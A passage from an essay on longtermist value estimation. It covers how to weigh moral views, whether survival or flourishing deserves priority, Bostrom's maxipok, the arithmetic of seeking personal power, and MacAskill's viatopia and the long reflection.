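The illustration gives every blocked future a value of zero, which is convenient but optimistic. If one future in a hundred has a value of −10 instead, Flourishing falls from 12% to 2%, and at −12 it is slightly negative. On a view where the worst futures have a value of −10,000, a chance of about one in 85,000 of such a future would cancel all the positive value in the table.

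Tomasik's essay gives some reasons to expect suffering even when nobody wants it. People might spread animal life to other planets, where most animals would die painfully soon after birth, as they often do on Earth. Scientists might simulate evolution in enough detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. Some computer programs might resemble the pain systems in our brains so closely that running them causes suffering, and their owners might keep using them because they are profitable. Tomasik also thinks the largest source of suffering could easily be one that nobody has imagined yet.

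Colonisation could also reduce suffering, for instance if people sent probes to rescue animals on other planets. Tomasik doubts this would be enough to change the balance. Nobody has found any such animals, and environmentalists might insist on leaving them alone. Even if every planet had suffering animals and the colonists were determined to help, they could end up running vastly more minds than they rescued, because life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy and a civilisation could capture much more. To reduce suffering overall, such a civilisation would have to keep suffering extremely rare among the minds it ran.

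The comparison changes if aliens would colonise the same region anyway. Tomasik supposes that colonisation guided by human values would have a value of −0.5, and colonisation by aliens a value of −1. Humans should then go if the chance of aliens arriving later is above 50%. But human values may not control what humans start. If there is a 50% chance that competition or a rogue AI takes over, with a value of −1, the expected value of human colonisation is

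0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75,

so the chance of aliens must be above 75%. He finds it hard to be that confident, given how little anyone knows about why we see no aliens. He also thinks human colonisation could be worse than alien colonisation, because minds more like ours might be more capable of suffering as we understand it.

These calculations count only suffering and compare colonisation with what would otherwise happen in the same part of space. To put them on the scale used here, an estimator has to weigh the suffering against whatever good the same civilisation produces. On a linear view, suffering counts the same whether it comes from a threat or a careless experiment, so the earlier figures for losses from executed threats apply here too.

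Some people hope that later generations will notice such problems and correct them, stopping colonisation if they discover it's bad and continuing otherwise. Tomasik replies that this assumes future people will do the right thing. He expects most people who found an enormous new source of computing power would use it to create more minds, even if a noticeable share of those minds suffered terribly.

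His argument also affects which AI takeovers count as failures to survive. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests that an intelligent machine devoted to making paperclips would still do science, perhaps by experimenting on sentient creatures, and would need huge numbers of worker robots that might be sentient. If such a takeover has a large negative value, the takeover belongs under Flourishing instead.

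### Averaging across moral views

The calculation so far assumes a linear view. On an easygoing view, which subtracts bads from goods and caps the total at a low level, every future that isn't blocked might be worth about 1, and Flourishing would be about 60%.

Suppose our estimator gives the linear view 80% credence and the easygoing view 20%. Her credence-weighted average is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 22%. The easygoing view contributes 12 percentage points, which is more than half the total even though she thinks that view is unlikely, and is already above MacAskill's range of 5% to 10%. Someone who averages this way and reports a figure in that range must give easygoing views less credence or expect worse outcomes than these scenarios describe.

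This average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and a best feasible future is the same on both views. Setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 was only a convention, so it doesn't support that assumption. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by a thousand would leave its rankings unchanged but give it a thousand times as much influence on the average.

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much this matters by assigning a credence of one-third to each of three versions of utilitarianism. The version with only a ceiling applies it after subtracting bads from goods.

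| Future | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If all three agree on the size of the difference between extinction and the best future, common-sense utopia scores the average of its row, which is 0.53. (Moorhouse and MacAskill give 54%, slightly more than their numbers imply.)

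We could instead assume that the difference in value between the worst future and the best is the same on all three views. That difference is 2 in each of the first two columns and 10,001 in the last. We divide each column by its difference and average the results, so the last column has almost no influence on comparisons between good futures. If we then rescale the averages so that extinction is again 0 and the best future is 1, common-sense utopia scores 0.40.

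Variance normalisation sets each view's scale using one probability distribution over all the possible outcomes, rather than a particular pair of futures. It divides each view's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around their average, so that every view has the same spread. No view then has higher stakes than another in general, though it can still have higher stakes in a particular choice.

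Using the table's values, suppose the best and worst futures each have a probability of 1%, and extinction and common-sense utopia each have 49%. The standard deviations are 0.14 for the linear view, 0.42 for the view with a ceiling and a floor, and 995 for the view with only a ceiling. Once each view's values are divided by its standard deviation, the difference between extinction and the best future is about 7.1 on the first view, 2.4 on the second and 0.001 on the third. The linear view has the most influence on the scores of good futures because it assigns almost equal value to the two likely outcomes and extreme values only to the rare ones. Common-sense utopia now scores 0.20.

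The remaining method compares the views in pairs. Suffering counts without limit on both the linear view and the view with only a ceiling, so any given amount of it is plausibly equally bad on both. Moorhouse and MacAskill support this by imagining lowering the ceiling on goods until almost nothing but suffering matters. Suffering seems to be as bad on such a view as it is on ordinary utilitarianism. To give the worst future the same value on both views, we have to multiply every number in the linear column by 10,000.

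Good futures then seem to have the same value on both views with ceilings, since any reason for setting the ceiling at a particular level applies to both. So the best future is worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on each of the others. Common-sense utopia scores (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/10,002, or about 0.0003.

### How the method can reverse a choice

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The cautious one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The next table shows the score for each option, with eutopia counted as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

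| Method of comparison | Common-sense utopia | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same difference from extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Same difference from worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Same difference from worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Same variance, best and worst at 1% each | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Same variance, best and worst at 0.01% each | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
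| Comparison in pairs | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With the first method, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction, because the view with only a ceiling keeps its full weight, and on that view a 10% chance of dystopia is a catastrophe. With the last method, the ambitious option is about ten times as good as the cautious one. Under variance normalisation, the ambitious option is clearly ahead with the assumptions above. Moorhouse and MacAskill, using their own assumptions about how likely different outcomes are, found the two options nearly equal, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

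That sensitivity is the main weakness of variance normalisation. Common-sense utopia falls from 0.20 to 0.03 when the best and worst futures become a hundred times rarer, though nobody's moral opinions have changed. One could also object to the aim of equalising the views, because if one moral view implies that the future matters enormously and another that it hardly matters, giving them the same spread removes a real disagreement.

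Moorhouse and MacAskill reject methods that fix the difference in value between two particular futures, because the results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On a linear view, the best feasible future then became more than a billion times better, while the value of one happy planet stayed the same. Anyone who held the difference in value between extinction and the best future constant would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about that planet. It would be odd to give the linear view so much less weight after learning that the universe is huge, because size matters more on that view than on any other.

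Comparing views in pairs avoids this problem, but each step relies on an intuition about where two views agree. The choice of that point seems to matter little here. If the linear view agreed with the others about the value of one common-sense utopia rather than about the worst future, we would multiply its numbers by 8,000 instead of 10,000, and common-sense utopia would still score 0.0003.

The more serious worry is that the linear view then determines almost the whole estimate. Even if the estimator gives it only 1% credence and divides the rest between the other two views, common-sense utopia scores less than 0.01. She may have rejected linear views because they were fanatical about small chances of enormous prizes, but now a small chance that one of them is true has much the same effect. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't press strong conclusions, but they think the most plausible methods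 give linear views more weight in choices between options better than extinction. They write that the fairest ways to handle this uncertainty "are themselves fussy".

The earlier average of 21% depended on the same choice. If the linear view's stakes are 10,000 times those of the easygoing view, the 20% credence in the easygoing view makes practically no difference, and Flourishing returns to about 12%.

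Uncertainty about whether values converge raises a similar problem. Forethought considers someone who cares more about what happens if humans, aliens and AIs would largely agree after reflection than if hardly any of them would. MacAskill says his own preferences are like this, because he thinks he is much more likely to have strong wishes about the whole cosmos if there would be broad agreement, and to end up with something closer to common sense if there wouldn't. The essay calls this a debatable reason to focus on the case where values converge.

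Suppose Flourishing is 10% with wide agreement and almost zero without it, and the two cases are equally likely. The plain average is 5%. If ten times as much is at stake in the case with wide agreement, the average weighted by stakes is (0.5 × 10 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1), or about 9%. Both averages are based on the same beliefs about what will happen.

### Counting the same thing twice

Many factors in an estimate overlap, so it is easy to count one more than once. The most obvious example is the 40% chance of a blocker. An estimator who has already given the futures with a blocker their own row might also multiply the total by 0.6 to allow for things going wrong, which would wrongly reduce it from 12% to 7%.

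Probabilities that assume good conditions need the same care. The 0.1 for broad convergence is the chance that people converge and nothing blocks them. Since 60% of futures aren't blocked, it implies a chance of about 17% given good conditions. Someone who thinks broad convergence has a 10% chance under good conditions should enter 0.06.

We can easily count AI takeover twice, once in Surviving and once in Flourishing. Suppose half the blocked futures are takeovers that leave almost no value. They belong in Surviving, so we should remove their 20 percentage points from the table and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.8. This raises Flourishing from 12% to about 15%. If we left these takeovers in the table and also lowered Surviving because of them, we would be double counting.

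Gains from trade are the easiest part to count twice. An estimator might raise altruists' share from 1% to 10%, using Moorhouse and MacAskill's guess about how common altruists are among people with linear preferences, and then multiply it by 5.5 because people who prefer nearby resources sell distant ones cheaply. Both increases come from buying out people who care little about distant galaxies, so she can use the second only if she has identified another group of sellers.

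An estimate can also count threats twice, once as a blocker and once as a deduction from the value of trade. Either treatment is reasonable if the estimator defines it in advance. For example, she could count only conflicts that destroy any chance of a good future as blockers, and deduct smaller losses from the value of trade.

### The case against a single number

The total in the illustration is 0.1177, but the last two digits are meaningless, and the first may not mean much either. Rounding to 12% makes the result look less precise but doesn't improve the inputs. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that it is very hard to reason clearly about the value of the future, and that biases are more likely to affect our judgement when experience and theory constrain it so little.

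A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate. Suppose the chance of a blocker is between 20% and 60%. Suppose also that, if nothing blocks the future, the chance of broad convergence is between 2% and 30% and the chance of partial convergence is 50%, and that trade is worth between −0.075 and 0.55. With the other values unchanged, Flourishing could be anywhere from −2% to 41%. None of these inputs is extreme, and the range doesn't yet account for uncertainty about the correct moral view.

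People who favour imprecise probabilities think we shouldn't always put probabilities on everything within the range and calculate one average, even though we could. On their approach, if the evidence doesn't favour any particular chance of blockers between 20% and 60%, a reasonable person can hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Each probability in the set gives a different estimate, and she has no best one to report. Crawford similarly doubts that anyone has a principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future.

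There may also be no precise value to estimate, since a thoughtful person may be unable to rank some futures against each other. More evidence could reduce her uncertainty about which will happen, but she still couldn't rank them. And if there is no fact about how much is at stake on one moral view compared with another, an average across views will depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

She can still draw some conclusions without settling on a single number. In the illustration, preventing threats without changing anything else raises Flourishing at every point in the range, so she can be confident that it helps. She can't say whether Flourishing is above 10%, because it is above 10% under some of the probabilities she considers reasonable and below it under others.

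The main argument for giving a number anyway is that people have to choose between projects, and their choices often imply one. Someone who funds one project instead of another because she thinks it should do more good has compared their effects, even if she never wrote the comparison down. Ranges are partly arbitrary too, since no evidence shows that the chance of a blocker can't be above 60%. If she makes the ranges wide enough to feel safe, almost every comparison between options may have no clear winner.

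Numbers also make it easier to notice a change of mind. A reader can see that MacAskill's estimate rose at least fivefold and ask which argument was responsible. If he had written only that the future would probably fall far short of its potential, that would have described both his old view and his new one.

Our estimator could reasonably publish the table of scenarios, a range, and a central figure for each moral view she takes seriously. If somebody insists on one number for all the views together, she can calculate it, but she should say how she compared the stakes across views. Switching between two reasonable methods changed the score of common-sense utopia from 0.53 to 0.0003, a much larger change than she could get by adjusting the chance of a blocker.

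## Using the estimate to choose between survival and improvement

An estimate of Flourishing can help someone decide whether to work on making survival more likely or on making the future better if humanity survives. With MacAskill's illustrative figures of 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, the future has an expected value of 0.08. Guaranteed survival would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02, while perfect Flourishing would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. Flourishing therefore has 36 times as much room for improvement. MacAskill points out that raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival this century.

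For other estimates, the ratio between the two gains is

S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F,

where S is Surviving and F is Flourishing. The table keeps Surviving at 80%.

| Flourishing | Gain from guaranteed survival | Gain from perfect Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.792 | 396 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 41% | 0.08 | 0.47 | 5.8 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.32 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
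| 95% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The range in the last calculation had a maximum of 41%, and the figure for an easygoing view was 60%. Survival offers more room for gain than improvement only if Flourishing is higher than Surviving. If Flourishing is negative, improvement has to come before survival.

An estimator who is unsure about Flourishing should average her estimates of it before calculating the ratio, rather than average the ratios. If she thinks 1% and 50% are equally likely, her average estimate is 25.5%, so perfect Flourishing would on average gain about 12 times as much as guaranteed survival. Averaging the ratios for the two estimates, 396 and 4, would give 200.

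### Neglect and tractability

Nobody can guarantee either survival or a perfect future, so the choice between working on one or the other also depends on how much extra work on each would achieve. Extra work usually achieves more on neglected problems, where few people are already working, and less on problems that are hard to influence. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the supplement that sets out the two-factor model, MacAskill and Trammell guess that poor Flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as failure to survive and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on.

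MacAskill and Trammell say that neglect and tractability roughly cancel out. If we multiply their guesses literally, extra work on Flourishing is 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on survival. They claim only that the two are at least roughly comparable in value, partly because tractability is the guess they trust least. If Flourishing were 1,000 to 10,000 times harder to influence, its advantage could disappear.

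MacAskill and Trammell argue that Flourishing is more neglected than survival because people already have strong reasons to want to survive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people put distant galaxies to their best use. But MacAskill and Trammell admit that this lack of interest also makes Flourishing harder to work on. Its advocates have to persuade people to care about distant galaxies, whereas someone worried about pandemics can try to convince people that a danger they already fear is real.

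A company or a foundation can also stockpile protective equipment without anyone's permission, whereas rules about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of space need governments to agree. Building a new field of research may take years, and advanced AI may have settled some of the questions by then. But MacAskill and Trammell recall that work on AI takeover once looked hopeless to them too, and became practical after years of research and the founding of specialised organisations. They suggest starting with small versions of the later problems, such as who may mine asteroids.

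The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on which worlds are most at risk. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Someone who prevents a catastrophe has a 95% chance of living in the badly run world, so the future she saves is worth only 1.9% on average. Guaranteed survival would then multiply expected value by about 1.04 instead of 1.25, because most of the value is in the world that would probably survive anyway.

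The correlation could also go the other way. If much more efficient AI programs are possible, AI may advance faster and be more dangerous, but a civilisation that survived could produce more value with the same computers. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, though they call this debatable.

They also note that others might use the stars if humanity died out. They think another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually, and that there is about an even chance of aliens settling our part of the cosmos. Human extinction would destroy less value if these other civilisations would do about as well as we would.

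### Bostrom's rule and its critics

Many people who care about the long-run future have followed a simpler policy, which Bostrom (2013) calls maxipok and defends in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule makes most sense if nearly all futures are either very good or nearly worthless, because preventing catastrophe is then the main way to make a difference.

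MacAskill and Assadi challenge the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought published in January 2026. They split the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and let P₀ and K₀ be the same quantities without the action. The action then changes expected value by

(P − P₀)K₀ + P(K − K₀).

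Bostrom's rule counts only the first part. Suppose terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with engineered pathogens, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%. It would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. If surviving without this government is worth 1 unit, the first part is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. Following the rule would mean creating the government, even though doing so would lower the expected value of the future by 0.04 units. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

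A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of the article, replied that the rule can't be false because it is a heuristic. Bostrom called it "at best" a rule of thumb. We should therefore judge it by how often it leads people to good decisions compared with other rules, and one case where it fails isn't enough to establish that. MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on any issue where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. That would include space law and the rights of digital minds, but it doesn't specify which laws or rights to support.

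Another commenter argued that survival is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should shape it. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, similarly asked whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as preventing extinction.

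Protection against dictatorship may appeal to people with very different ideals, because none of them wants to live under someone else's dictator. *How to make the future better* suggests requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and having armed forces buy AI from several suppliers.

MacAskill and Assadi think intermediate futures are likely because groups will divide up the future's resources. The commenter pointed out that with a vast number of groups, good and bad uses would average out, so most surviving futures would be about equally good. If a million equal groups each have an independent 10% chance of using their share perfectly, and otherwise achieve nothing, the total value will almost certainly be very close to 10% of the maximum. Raising every group's chance to 11% would still raise the total by a tenth, but somebody would have to influence all the groups at once, probably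 before they separated.

### Whether improvements last and go the right way

Sceptics about lock-in think that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi answer that even this view would support maximising only the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives, which is a narrower rule than Bostrom's. Preventing an AI takeover would no longer count under this rule, because even if the AI killed everyone, its own civilisation would carry on.

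They also reject the premise. They think people or AI systems could make some arrangements effectively permanent this century, mainly through AI-enforced institutions and claims to star systems, and that this is at least as likely as human extinction in that time. One commenter doubted that even AI could keep values fixed. An AI that enforces a constitution must keep learning about the world, and new evidence could change how it interprets the constitution's words. A law protecting "persons", for example, would have very different effects if the AI changed its mind about which beings are persons. The commenter added that a rational agent sometimes acts at random, so over a long enough time it might end its own regime by chance.

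Even a lasting change may not be an improvement. MacAskill and Trammell concede that the effects of early action on distant problems are often hard to predict. They think the estimated value of such work should often be discounted heavily for this reason, but that the work can be well worth doing even after a 90% discount. MacAskill mentions in a footnote that many people who try to prevent astronomical suffering have concluded that they are "clueless" about what would help.

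These doubts compound. Suppose equal effort would close the same proportion of each gap, so that work on Flourishing starts out 36 times as valuable as work on survival. If its effects have only a 10% chance of lasting, the advantage falls to 3.6 times. If there is also a 45% chance that the work does as much harm as it would otherwise do good, nine-tenths of the remaining benefit cancels out, and work on Flourishing is about a third as valuable as work on survival. Someone can therefore accept a low estimate of Flourishing and still prioritize survival, as long as she is fairly sure that her work on survival won't do harm in the same way, as it could in the world government example.

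### Seeking power for oneself

A low estimate might also seem to justify seeking personal power. Someone who believes that a mostly-great future is a narrow target, and that other people will never come to share her values, may think she can hit it only by controlling more of the world herself. Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill test this reasoning with some arithmetic.

They start with the possibility that beings with different preferences hardly ever converge. Suppose the person has a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she had all the power. A very successful career increases her power a hundredfold. If the value of the future rises in proportion, it reaches a millionth of the maximum, a gain of about one part in a million.

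Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with the possibility that a reasonably large share of humans, aliens and AIs would converge. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing 10% in that case, raising Surviving by a thousandth of a percentage point would add 0.1 × 0.00001, which is also one part in a million. Raising Flourishing by about an eight-thousandth of a percentage point would add the same amount. They believe that a person who devotes her life to either can do more than this. For comparison, if 10,000 people together lowered the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, each would on average have lowered it by a thousandth of a point.

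The calculation favors power-seeking by assuming that all the value she expects grows with her power. At the start, her own share accounts for only a tenth of that value, and there is no obvious reason for the other nine-tenths to grow too. If only her own contribution grows, the gain is about one part in ten million.

A sceptic can object that the comparison ignores how likely each possibility is. Someone who is 99% sure that values won't converge should give the gain from power-seeking 99 times as much weight. To match the original gain of one part in a million, her other work would then have to raise Surviving by about a tenth of a percentage point, which few people could expect to do alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill's other reason for acting as if convergence is possible is that more may be at stake if it is. That is debatable, and it won't persuade someone who would care just as strongly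 about the whole cosmos either way.

Someone who expects humans to converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens would have no need for personal power, but would have a strong reason to keep power in human hands. If they expected convergence only within their own country or religion, they might want that group to hold power.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make an exception for people who could greatly multiply their power. If someone went from a millionth of all power to a thousandth, her own contribution would gain about one part in a thousand, as much as raising Surviving by one percentage point in the other case. So the people with the best chance of seizing power are the least likely to be discouraged by this arithmetic.

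They need other reasons to hold back, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say there are some. One might be that rivals can reason the same way, and a thousand people fighting for control can't all gain. Someone who seized power might also be wrong about what is good, and nobody could then stop her. People with an easygoing view have little reason to seek power, because they expect most futures to be good whoever is in charge.

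### A waystation instead of a destination

Even if we don't know which future is best, we can try to put society in a good position to find out and get there. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill calls this position viatopia, a stage that society passes through while heading for a near-best future, even if nobody knows yet what that future will be like. He compares it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to see the landscape before they choose a direction.

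MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it, but past generations have been confident about ideals that their descendants found appalling. Protopianism, a term he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, avoids this risk by solving the most urgent problems one at a time, without any larger plan. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough if superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than the best humans at everything) creates many huge problems at once and people have to decide which matter most.

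The philosopher John Rawls used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes a similar list for whole societies, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to trade and avoid wars, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia might also keep many possible futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win over time. Working towards a viatopia therefore combines survival with improvement, and doesn't require knowing how many people there should be or what makes a life go best.

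A commenter on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim*, a forum copy of MacAskill's essay, asked when the approach would recommend anything different from protopianism, which also promotes wealth and health. The essay suggests one possible case, in which people have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and safer first. Someone who always tackles the most urgent problem might speed it up.

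The earlier bargaining example also suggests that the timing of wealth matters. If A grew rich before they made a deal, B got only 10% of the distant resources instead of 55%. Wealth is on MacAskill's list, but a society that becomes wealthy before making such deals could lose some of the gains from trade.

The same commenter suggested that well-regulated markets might be the best route to a good future. Another replied that the economic theorem behind this idea shows only that perfect markets reach an outcome where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. One person could own almost everything in such an outcome while billions stayed poor. Both agreed that redistribution would also be important.

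Aiming for viatopia doesn't commit people to one ideal, but they still need some sense of which societies are on track for a near-best future. Someone who expects reflection to make people's values converge would recommend open debate, while someone who doesn't would care more about dividing power fairly and helping people trade. Two of MacAskill's conditions could also conflict, because he wants to keep many futures open but also wants viatopia's institutions to be stable and hard to overturn.

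### The long reflection

MacAskill describes viatopia as a more general version of the long reflection, an idea that he and Ord promoted earlier. In the long reflection, humanity first reduces extinction risk to almost nothing, then postpones irreversible projects such as settling the stars while it spends a long time working out what is valuable. In an interview quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill presented it as a goal that people with very different values could share. He imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, a tiny part of a future that might last billions of years. Other proposals for the length of the reflection range from a few centuries to a million years.

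Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, calls the idea of a long reflection "spectacularly bad". In passages quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices add up within decades to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. In his view, preventing such changes for centuries would take a far more intrusive world government than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static society and come to think of it as ideal. If any small group could veto ending the reflection, it might never end.

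Some replies on that page say that the alternatives are worse, since they include extinction and competition that destroys what people value. Another points out that most of history was static compared with the last two centuries, so people may be able to live with slow change. That makes the reflection look easier to sustain, but it also makes it more plausible that the reflection would never end, as Hanson fears. Another reply proposes allowing changes that are hard to undo and forbidding only those that nobody could ever undo. But a critic of the idea answered that, with enough effort and resources, perhaps everything except extinction could be undone.

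Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity would have to make many of the most important decisions before the reflection could begin. For example, ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and whether to have one is the kind of question people were supposed to reflect on first. He also expects some groups to break the agreement to wait so they can claim the stars first. The more likely this seems, the less reason others have to wait.

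Stocker counts about 500 generations in 10,000 years. If each had a 99% chance of keeping to the agreement, the reflection would have less than a 1% chance of lasting that long. For a 50% chance, each generation would need to be about 99.86% likely to keep to it.

Stocker considers whether computers could make the reflection much shorter. On one estimate, a computer the size of a planet could do a million times as much computation in a second as all human brains have done in history. But people would have to build it first, and they might make irreversible mistakes before they finished. He also doubts that more thinking would produce one answer, because some good ways of organising society may be incompatible.

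Viatopia is less vulnerable to these objections because it doesn't require society to stand still for thousands of years. But someone would still have to prevent a few permanent decisions, such as early claims to other star systems. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on such claims, and treaties that expire unless governments renew them. Hanson accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A ban lasting decades might qualify, but one lasting thousands of years would need the kind of world government he fears.
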